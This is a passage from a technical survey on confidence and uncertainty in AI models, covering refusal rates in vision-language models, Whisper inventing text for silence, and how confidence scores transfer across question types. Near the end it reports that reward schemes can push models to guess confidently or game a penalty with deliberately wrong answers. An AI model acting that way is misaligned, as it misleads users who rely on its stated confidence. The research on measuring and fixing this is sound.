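| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 79.9% | 23.6% |

The last column gives the percentage of questions that switched between an answer and a refusal in either direction. For InternVL3-2B, the refusal rate fell by 7.6 points when the instruction moved after the question, but 17.6% of the questions switched. About 12.6% must have changed from refusal to answer and 5.0% from answer to refusal. Moving the instruction did more than shift a threshold on a fixed ranking of the questions, since any switches would then have been in the same direction.

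Models can also refuse for the wrong reason. Placing an instruction to decline harmful requests before harmless questions raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate by 13.2 points but had little effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Training produced much larger changes. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, the three models refused 87.7% to 94.9% of the questions without any special instruction. But up to 30.8% of the replies contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer, so a program that only searched for refusal phrases would miss the attempted answer. The fine-tuned models still described each of 176 images on request, which is reassuring, although describing an image is easier than answering a specific question about a partly readable photograph.

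Suresh and colleagues also increased refusals by changing the model's hidden states directly. They took the average difference between the hidden states for questions the model refused and questions it answered, then added a multiple of that difference while the model ran. With the same images and questions, total refusals rose by 1.1 to 15.1 points across 21 comparisons. A refusal therefore depends on the model's general tendency to decline as well as on the evidence in the picture.

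These experiments did not involve damaged photographs, and about a third of the questions were subjective or philosophical. The sensitivity to wording still matters for deferral, because a refusal rate measured with one prompt may not hold after someone edits the prompt, even if the cameras and photographs stay the same.

### Is stated confidence a measurement or testimony?

Most of these studies judge stated confidence by whether it matches accuracy. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) argues that this is a category error. It holds that this standard, called calibration, suits numerical outputs such as token probabilities, but that a sentence like "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, which people should judge as they would a witness's report of what they saw.

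Under this argument, such a witness should meet three standards. Its confidence should respond to defeaters, which are facts that undercut the reasons for a belief, such as fog between a witness and a car. Its confidence should also fit the reasons it gives, and what it says should be consistent with what the image shows.

The paper illustrates the argument by testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items under noise, occlusion, textual challenges and "empty pressure" (pushback that offers no new reason). The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but under mild degradation its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited weakened. Thirty items are too few to estimate how common this failure is.

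*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) provides related evidence from an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It varied parts of the written analysis that the model produces before its confidence score, and used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how much the distribution of scores changed. For visual confidence, the divergence was at most 0.1 in about 64–73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, that share rose to 70–79%, so the score depended even less on the written analysis. A stable score is not necessarily a fault, though, if the image supports the altered analyses about equally well.

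A defender of calibration can reply that the testimony argument attacks only a weak form of it. Suppose a model states 70% on every photograph and gets 95 of 100 clean ones and 45 of 100 damaged ones right. Its pooled accuracy is 70% and its ECE is zero, although its confidence ignores the damage completely. The remedy is to require calibration at each severity $s$ separately:

$$P(\text{right} \mid c, s) = c \quad \text{for every confidence } c \text{ that occurs at severity } s$$

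Averaging both sides over the answers at that severity gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[c \mid s]$$

so average confidence has to fall exactly as far as accuracy does. This is the level test, and the model that always states 70% fails it by 25 points in each condition. The defender can treat a textual challenge or empty pressure as a further condition and apply the same requirement.

On this reply, confidence should fall as much as accuracy does, whereas the idea of testimony leaves the amount open. Mild damage often has little effect on accuracy. In Ferdous's first study, for example, Qwen2-VL was right 99% of the time both on clean photographs and on photographs rotated by 20 degrees. Lowering its confidence to 80% for the rotated ones would seem more cautious but would be a worse estimate of its accuracy. Confidence near the maximum under mild degradation is therefore a fault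 only if accuracy has fallen further than confidence. The testimony paper does report overconfidence in its probe, but with 30 items even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%.

The stricter form of calibration is hard to apply in practice because it needs labelled examples for every condition that matters. The testimony approach suggests an easier check. An engineer can take one photograph, cover the part that the model cites as its reason, and ask again. If the confidence doesn't change, either the model had other good evidence or the stated reason had little to do with the confidence. The engineer can investigate this without knowing the correct answer.

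The importance of a model's stated reasons depends on who uses its confidence score. An automatic deferral system uses only the score, so good calibration at each severity and a good ranking are enough. A person also reads the reasons, and if the model says that a label is half covered but that it is 95% sure, the person has to decide which part of the reply to believe.

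## A speech recognizer given silence and noise

A recording can lack evidence, as a dark photograph can, but if nobody speaks, we still know the correct transcript is empty. Whisper, a family of speech recognizers that OpenAI released in 2022, often writes a fluent sentence instead. Its software uses two internal confidence scores to decide when to delete such sentences, so Whisper is a good test of whether those scores still work when there is nothing to transcribe.

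### How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), cuts a recording into 30-second windows and converts each one into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. An encoder network turns the spectrogram into hidden states. A decoder network then writes the transcript token by token, using those hidden states and the text so far. The decoder is in effect a language model with access to sound, and Radford and colleagues suspect it is partly why Whisper transcribes difficult audio well.

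Whisper's training data were 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Many of the transcripts include speakers' names, so early versions of the model added names to their own transcripts. These names were plausible but almost always wrong. Thirty seconds of audio rarely reveal who is speaking, so the names came from patterns in the text. Further training on transcripts without speaker names removed this behavior.

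When the recording is silent, the whole sentence can come from such patterns. A recording that contains only a hum leaves the prior probabilities unchanged, as a black frame does. For a model that assumes somebody is speaking, the prior is how common each sentence is among transcripts in general. The four dishes were equally likely, but some sentences are far more common than others, so the model can be quite confident in one of them. In Whisper's model card, OpenAI (2022) similarly hypothesized that the model mixes predicting the next word with transcribing the audio.

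The invented texts fit this explanation. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found in a large test on sounds without speech that "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of the invented texts. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) gives another likely cause, that silence and music in the training data may have been paired with unrelated text. If many silent video endings had the caption "thanks for watching", high confidence in that phrase would have been justified on the training data.

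### Two scores joined by "and"

Radford and colleagues included some windows without speech in the training data. For these, the decoder learned to produce a no-speech marker where it would otherwise name the language. The probability of that marker is the no-speech probability, $p_{\text{ns}}$. The software generates text regardless of this probability, then determines whether to keep the text.

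The second score, $\ell$, is the average log-probability of the text's tokens, which is the logarithm of their geometric mean and so a form of internal confidence. By default, the software skips a window only if

$$p_{\text{ns}} > 0.6 \quad \text{and} \quad \ell < -1.0$$

Both the original paper and the parameter documentation hosted by Mintlify give these thresholds. An average log-probability of −1.0 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$.

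Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech probability alone was not enough to identify windows without speech. Adding a rule that combined it with a second condition lowered the average word error rate on seven collections of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%. (Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.) But requiring both conditions can only reduce the number of windows skipped, which protects real speech from deletion but lets more invented text through.

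Suppose a window of street noise has a no-speech probability of 0.95, and the decoder writes a three-token phrase with token probabilities of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. Then

$$\ell = \frac{\log 0.70 + \log 0.85 + \log 0.95}{3} \approx -0.19$$

The geometric mean is 0.83, far above 0.37, so the software keeps the phrase and would keep it even if the no-speech probability were 0.999.

The token probabilities are conditional on somebody speaking, because the decoder generates the text after a language token. Taken at face value, the two scores give this phrase a probability of at most $0.05 \times 0.70 \times 0.85 \times 0.95 \approx 0.03$. The default rule is flawed because it doesn't multiply them, so confidence in the wording can override strong evidence that there is no speech.

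Averaging makes the second condition even weaker. If the last three tokens of a four-token stock phrase are nearly certain, the average falls below −1.0 only when the first token's probability is below $e^{-4}$, or about 2%. The recognizer can keep a ten-token sentence even if the model gives its exact wording a probability of 1 in 20,000.

The same score controls retries. If the average log-probability is below −1.0 or the text is very repetitive, the software decodes the window again with more randomness. According to the commit message for OpenAI's *Bugfix*, an earlier version could treat repetitive text as silence when deciding whether to retry, but not when deciding whether to delete it. Such text could therefore stay in the transcript without a retry.

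### Invented sentences in recordings

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts (roughly 130) contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38% (about 50) were explicitly harmful, for example because they perpetuated violence or implied false authority.

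*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity. This is a correlation, and people who pause often may also be harder to transcribe for other reasons.

Barański and colleagues added silence or non-speech sound before, after, or on both sides of 80 spoken clips that Whisper's large-v3 model had transcribed correctly. The clips averaged about 10 seconds. They counted a transcript as containing an invention if it had a repeating loop or a phrase from a list of common inventions, so they would have missed unusual ones. The rate rose from 0.3% with one-second additions to 11.9% at 10 seconds, 27.8% at 20 and 44.5% at 30. Averaged over all lengths, silence led to inventions nearly as often as sound (17.1% against 21.1%).

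This supports a causal link with long gaps, although the gaps were around the speech, not inside it. Part of the rise may come from the software, since longer additions push a file past the 30-second window and trigger extra decoding rules.

Their largest test used 301,317 files without speech: environmental and other recorded sounds, artificial noise and pure silence. They removed music because its labels did not reliably show whether anyone was singing. Large-v3 wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the files.

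The particular sound had only a limited effect on the text. When the researchers cut or extended 200 files to new lengths, at most 31% of the resulting inventions matched the text for the original file. The rate was 52% for one-second clips, 12% at 10 seconds and 62% at 30 seconds. (These files were unusually prone to inventions, with a rate of 70.5% at their original lengths.)

### Do the scores separate invented text from real speech?

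Two studies give a rough idea of how much less effective the deletion rule is when it requires both conditions. Both studies ran Whisper on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city sounds. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala deleted text whenever the no-speech probability exceeded 0.6, while Aparin and colleagues used the default two-condition rule.

| Model | Clips that pass, no-speech probability alone | Clips that pass, both conditions |
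|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 12.3% | 67.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 76.1% | 95.2% |

For the small model, the second condition seems to cancel most of the first one's effect. Some of the difference may come from counting methods, since Aparin and colleagues count every clip that passes the rule, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala count only clips with text left over. But a gap of 55 points is hard to attribute to counting alone.

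The no-speech probability carries information in some models. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala varied its threshold for Whisper medium, using three sets of non-speech clips and LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

| No-speech threshold | Non-speech clips with invented text | Real speech deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.80% |
| 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.35% |
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 0.14% |
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.09% |

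Lowering the threshold to 0.4 more than halves the inventions and deletes less than 1% of the speech. The threshold has much less effect on large-v3. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced inventions only from about 47% to 46%, so most of that model's failures on noise have a no-speech probability below 0.5, which makes the probability a weaker warning than it is for the smaller model. The speech loss was measured on clean audiobooks, which are an easy test, and could be greater with faint or distant voices.

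It is less clear how well token probability separates invented from real transcripts as noise increases. Aparin and colleagues say that invented transcripts often have high average log-probabilities. With large-v3, 86.8% of their 26,963 non-speech clips passed the default rule. But this result is for one pair of thresholds and is not an AUROC for invented against real transcripts.

*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) is closer in design. It measures Whisper's token probabilities as noise in spoken recordings increases, and calls a token overconfident if it is wrong but has a probability of at least 0.7. It first excludes obvious inventions, using low average log-probability and high no-speech probability among its criteria. The study therefore mostly concerns misheard words. It cannot show how well these scores detect inventions, because it excluded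 the ones they detect most easily.

Hidden states may be more useful. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tried to detect text that large-v3 had invented, using human-annotated recordings of real speech. Classifiers trained on the decoder's hidden states did better than text statistics or a language model judge, and didn't need a correct transcript for comparison. Adding the text statistics improved detection further. These results resemble those of Mann and colleagues' hidden-state probes, and both methods need labelled examples for training.

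### A voice detector before the model

A voice activity detector is a separate program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. The system sends only those parts to the recognizer, so the recognizer is less likely to produce text for silence.

Barański and colleagues compared two detectors against a filter that removes loops and common invented phrases from the finished transcript. They again surrounded speech with non-speech sounds. In the "overlapping" version, these sounds also continued during the speech.

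| Method | Word error rate, separate noise | Word error rate, overlapping noise |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| WebRTC detector | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Silero detector | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Phrase and loop filter | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero detector and filter | 6.5% | 9.4% |

Word error rate can exceed 100% because every invented word counts as an error. Silero removed most of the added errors, while WebRTC left many of them. The word error rates are better evidence than the paper's finding that the filter reduced detected inventions to zero. That result was guaranteed, because the filter removes exactly what the test counts.

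A phrase filter depends heavily on its list. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a smaller list from 1,200 environmental sounds, and filtering with it reduced inventions on UrbanSound8K only from 76.1% to 75.4%. They also tested the detector in WhisperX, a transcription system built around Whisper, and their own method, projection. Projection compares the decoder's hidden states on noise that produces text with those on noise that does not, finds the main directions in which they differ, and removes those directions while the model runs. The gated version removes them only if the original no-speech probability is at least 0.05.

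| Large-v3 | Non-speech clips with invented text | Word error rate, clean / harder speech | Real speech deleted, clean / harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 47.2% | 4.06% / 5.87% | 0.04% / 0% |
| WhisperX detector | 5.24% | 2.67% / 4.74% | 0% / 0% |
| Gated projection | 4.09% | 6.17% / 6.57% | 2.86% / 1.40% |
| Projection on every input | 0.85% | 12.95% / 13.13% | 10.50% / 11.47% |

The first column is an average over three datasets (for the untreated model, calculated here from the published rates). Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala favour gated projection because it needs no external detector. But it reduces inventions by only about one percentage point more than WhisperX does, and it deletes up to 2.86% of real utterances, while WhisperX deletes none. For most uses, the detector looks like the better choice.

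A speech detector only has to decide whether there is any speech, which is easier than transcribing it, and it has no sentence to complete. Image-quality checks similarly screen photographs before they reach a vision-language model. But a detector needs its own threshold, and these tests provide little evidence of how often it would delete whispers or faint voices.

### Training the model to write nothing

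Fine-tuning can make a recognizer output an empty transcript for silence, without a separate detector. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that this cut invented text on non-speech audio by over 80%, with almost no change in speech recognition accuracy. The method finds the decoder attention heads (units that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones) that contribute most to the invented text. It then trains those heads on non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts.

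On UrbanSound8K, the fine-tuned large-v3 still wrote text for 15.5% of the clips. Its word error rate on clean LibriSpeech was 2.19%, compared with 2.11% for the original model in Aparin and colleagues' test. When the selected heads were switched off without any training, the model wrote text for 24.1% of the clips and its word error rate rose to 3.57%. According to Aparin and colleagues, the method's developers also used UrbanSound8K to select the heads, so the results on that dataset are probably optimistic.

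Aparin and colleagues tried to get a similar effect without retraining, by changing a few features of the encoder's hidden states that predict invented text. The strongest version reduced the share of UrbanSound8K clips that passed the default rule from 96.0% to 19.9%. English recognition got somewhat worse, but on AISHELL-1, a Chinese dataset, the character error rate rose from 10.5% to 66.2%, which made the recognizer nearly unusable. One likely reason is that the extra network used to find the features was trained without Chinese speech.

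### Newer recognizers

Whisper is still in commercial use. OpenAI's *Create transcription* documentation lists whisper-1, which runs version 2 of the open model, alongside newer recognizers such as gpt-4o-transcribe. Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper learned from transcripts that Whisper produced, but they may not invent text as often as Whisper does. *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper invents less than the original on long recordings.

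*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper model, tested recent speech recognizers on noise files for which the correct output is no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. The paper's own system, trained to recognize uncertain signals, did so for 4.5%.

These rates are not directly comparable with Whisper's, because they come from different files and the rate depends strongly on the type and length of the sound. The noise set also comes from the same paper as the system that did best on it. The comparison does not include gpt-4o-transcribe, and it measures only whether the recognizers produced text, not whether their confidence was lower when they did.

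## Language models asked about unfamiliar kinds of question

A question can be complete and readable but still out of distribution. For example, a company might check a chatbot's confidence scores on trivia and then let customers ask it about arithmetic or medicine. A confidence method built on one kind of question may not work on another.

An unfamiliar question is different from a hard one. TriviaQA and SimpleQA both contain short factual questions, but SimpleQA's are much more obscure, so moving from TriviaQA to SimpleQA mostly changes the difficulty. Moving from TriviaQA to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changes the kind of question, because wrong answers tend to come from faulty reasoning rather than a missing fact. Harder questions mainly make the level test harder to pass, since confidence has to fall with accuracy, while a new kind of question can also make the ranking worse.

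The risk also depends on the method, because token probability and semantic entropy need labelled examples only to set a threshold, while a hidden-state classifier must be trained on them to produce a score.

### An early test of transfer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to predict, from a question alone, whether they could answer it. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and fine-tuned the model to predict the share that were right. They then tried the fine-tuned model on other tasks and compared it with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage.

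The table gives their results for a model with 52 billion parameters. AUROC here compares questions the model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so zero is perfect and always giving 50% confidence scores 0.25.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
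|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the classifier trained on trivia ranked questions very well, but its confidence levels were wrong. On LAMBADA, it gave uniformly low scores and did worse than a constant score of 50% would have. Broader training helped on GSM8K but also made the classifier overconfident, when it had previously been mostly underconfident.

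The score did respond to evidence in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article containing the answer, although the training had not included such articles.

### Three kinds of score on the same questions

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared token probability, hidden states and stated confidence in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained it by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering, rewarding only correct answers. They trained one version on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, and another on maths problems. The table gives AUROC for detecting errors, both on the training subject and averaged over datasets from other subjects.

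| Confidence score | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Maths | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Linear classifier on hidden states | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Second language model trained as a classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

None of these scores exceeded 0.60 on the other datasets. The second language model's score fell the most, from 0.78 on maths to 0.55 elsewhere, even though that model is as large as the one it was judging. Token probability was the best score on HotpotQA but almost useless on maths, even without a change of subject. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer during its written reasoning, which inflates the probabilities of the answer tokens that follow.

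### Thresholds set on other questions

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested how well thresholds for 19 uncertainty estimation methods transfer between datasets. They chose thresholds on one dataset to catch a target share of wrong answers, then applied them to TriviaQA. The table gives the average difference between the target share and the share actually caught for Llama-3-8B, over all targets from 0 to 100%.

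| Method | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions (also factual) | Set on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

An error of 0.073 means an engineer who aimed to catch 80% of the wrong answers might typically catch 73% or 87%. For stated confidence, the typical miss was 28 points. It was 17 points even without any shift, probably because a model that gives only a few round numbers leaves few usable thresholds.

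Semantic entropy was one of only three methods with consistently low errors across both models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models, the GSM8K threshold gave an error of 0.045 with semantic entropy and 0.142 with stated confidence. This is encouraging, but a threshold that catches the intended share of errors may still reject many correct answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that combining semantic entropy with token probabilities does not solve semantic entropy's known problem with errors that a model repeats confidently.

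Rescaling a confidence score that needs no training can undo its advantage. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a calibration method based on token probability. The method worked well on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when moved from one maths dataset to another.

### When hidden-state classifiers transfer

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, report one of the best transfer results. They trained a linear classifier on hidden states from Qwen3-14B, recorded just before the model answered each TriviaQA question. They then applied it unchanged to three other sets of factual questions.

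| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, hidden-state classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The classifier also ranked answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.91 versus 0.81 on EntityQuestions and 0.83 versus 0.71 on NQ-open.

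A constant confidence of zero would score an ECE of only 0.066 on SimpleQA, so the fall in confidence is more informative than a low ECE. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, so the classifier's average must have fallen from at least 71% on TriviaQA to at most 14% on SimpleQA. If the model was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence fell only from about 91% to 73%. The classifier therefore passes the level test for a large change in difficulty, although the kind of question stayed the same.

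Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested larger changes. They trained more than 2,000 classifiers and measured how well each identified unreliable answers, using the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 for an ideal ranking and 0 for a random one. Its values are therefore not comparable with AUROC. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B with a simple classifier on middle-layer hidden states.

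| Classifier's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No training: probability of the whole answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

The probability of the whole answer beat this classifier on short answers whenever the classifier was trained on data from elsewhere. Neither was much use for long answers. The test measures only ranking, so the 0.57 is not evidence that a threshold on answer probability would transfer.

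Part of the classifier's drop in performance after a change of task depends on how the researchers scored correctness. The classifier kept 66% to 71% of its original performance when a language model judged the short answers, compared with 51% to 56% under the main automatic measure.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). They trained a linear classifier on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. Classifiers trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA worked on the other two, but classifiers transferred poorly to and from biology and maths. Training on a mixture of all the other tasks did not solve the problem.

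A linear classifier computes a confidence $c$ from a hidden state $h$ with a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$\log \frac{c}{1-c} = w \cdot h + b$$

If a new subject shifts every hidden state by the same amount $\delta$, every logit changes by $w \cdot \delta$. The answers stay in the same order, but their confidences change. For example, if $w \cdot \delta = 2$, a confidence of 50% becomes 88%. This could explain why Xi and colleagues' classifier could still rank answers on the maths set MATH-500 when its probabilities were no longer accurate.

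The ranking itself fails if right and wrong answers differ along another direction in the new subject. Azizian and colleagues found that the classifiers' weights for most pairs of tasks pointed in quite different directions, and that classifiers with more similar weights transferred better. The correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59, which accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer, so direction is probably only part of the cause.

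A classifier that ranks examples almost perfectly on familiar data can rank them worse than chance on another kind of data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested classifiers for true and false statements and for several kinds of lying. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, but one fell to about 0.28 on another kind, where chance is 0.5. This result concerns lying rather than a model's mistakes.

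There are exceptions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that classifiers trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set, than classifiers trained on MMLU itself. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) trained a classifier to detect vague medical questions, and its AUROC stayed above 0.85 on a different medical dataset, down from nearly 1.0. However, both datasets were medical, and detecting a vague question is a different task from detecting a wrong answer.

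### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues added a penalty based on the Brier score. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows the reward for different stated confidences.

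| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The honest 60% does best. In general, if the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[ p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

which is highest when $q = p$. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. At that point the reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

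The correctness term is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the maximum reward of zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, while the honest 60% answer would get −0.24. The choice of penalty matters too. The logarithmic score is also proper, but even with the correctness term it would give the honest 60% answer an expected reward of $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.073$, which is still less than the zero for the deliberately wrong answer.

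The reward is also closely related to deferral. Suppose a system with threshold $\tau$ gains $1 - \tau$ for each right answer it gives, loses $\tau$ for each wrong one, and gets nothing for deferring. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives exactly the same reward:

$$2 \int_0^q (z - \tau)\, d\tau = 2zq - q^2 = z - (q-z)^2$$

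Training with this reward therefore prepares the confidence score for use at any threshold. But the reward applies only to training questions, and the proof does not cover the confidence the model will state on other kinds of question.

Damani and colleagues call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The next table compares stated confidence after ordinary training and after RLCR, on the same datasets as before.

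| Training | ECE, training subject | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, training subject | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Maths, correctness only | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Maths, RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Maths, RLCR after imitating example analyses | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

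The HotpotQA result is the strongest evidence here that a trained confidence signal can still work in a new domain. Average AUROC hardly fell on the six other datasets, which included maths, science and common-sense questions. The training questions may have helped. The researchers had removed one or both of the necessary passages from two-thirds of them, which gave the model many chances to learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing.

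Calibration transferred less well. ECE was seven times as high on the other datasets as on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that it is often still high in absolute terms. The Brier score on the other datasets was 0.21, not far below the 0.25 that a constant confidence equal to the average accuracy of 56% would have scored. Ordinary training scored 0.46, so much of the improvement over it came from avoiding extreme overconfidence.

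The version in the last row had the best calibration outside maths, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

### Near and distant changes in later work

Xi and colleagues tried to make stated confidence reflect the hidden-state signal. They had the model generate answers with written reasoning, replaced its confidence numbers with the classifier's scores, and fine-tuned a model on the edited text. In one example, the model wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence, and the edit lowered this to 66%. Fine-tuning reduced average ECE on the three other factual datasets from 0.542 to 0.113. This is good evidence that the method works for harder or differently worded factual questions, but it does not establish that the method works for maths or medicine.

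Several other gains have been shown only under similarly mild changes. *BaseCal* (2026) reports almost no average change in ECE when its method was transferred among four factual datasets. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that calibration held up when testing moved from easy science questions to harder ones and to two other question sets. *EpiCaR* (2026) trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, another maths dataset. It maintained or improved AUROC, but some versions had a high ECE, so even under this mild change, preserving ranking did not ensure good calibration.

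Tests across more varied subjects give mixed results. *CALIBER* (2026) tested its method on trivia, SimpleQA and graduate-level science questions, and found it better calibrated than most alternatives. On SimpleQA, CALIBER had higher AUROC than a competing method but also higher ECE. *CritiCal* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on confidence targets worked less well out of distribution, but training on written critiques improved both ECE and AUROC there.

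In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a method for adjusting confidence expressed in words lost about half its benefit when it was trained on a different dataset. It reduced calibration error on reading-comprehension questions by 0.137 when trained on the same dataset, but by only 0.066 when trained on MMLU.

### Typos and missing text

A typo is the closest text equivalent of mild image noise. Bakman and colleagues replaced, swapped, deleted or inserted one or two characters in each question, and most of the 19 methods still ranked answers about as well as before. Most readers would still understand questions with such slight damage, so the test does not show how confidence would change as more of the words became nonsense.

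Telling models to be confident and avoid hesitation harmed their uncertainty estimates more than the typos did, especially for token-probability methods in GPT-4o-mini. This is a failure of the confidence score, because the facts needed to answer had not changed.

Deleting part of a question, like darkening a photograph, can make the answer unrecoverable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes maths and science problems with everything before the final question removed. It combines these with other datasets, 20 in all, and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, have no known answer, or depend on events after the model's training. A language model classified each reply as abstaining or not, matching human labels 88% of the time.

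Results for the 20 models ranged from nearly perfect abstention on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. The models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence of how current products behave.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were fine-tuned from. They abstained less even on maths and science questions, where they were more accurate. In a third model family, Tülu, abstention also worsened after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

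The reward is a likely explanation. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. RLCR removes most of the incentive to guess, because the same guess reported with 5% confidence earns only 0.0025 on average. It still relies on a threshold to turn low confidence into abstention.

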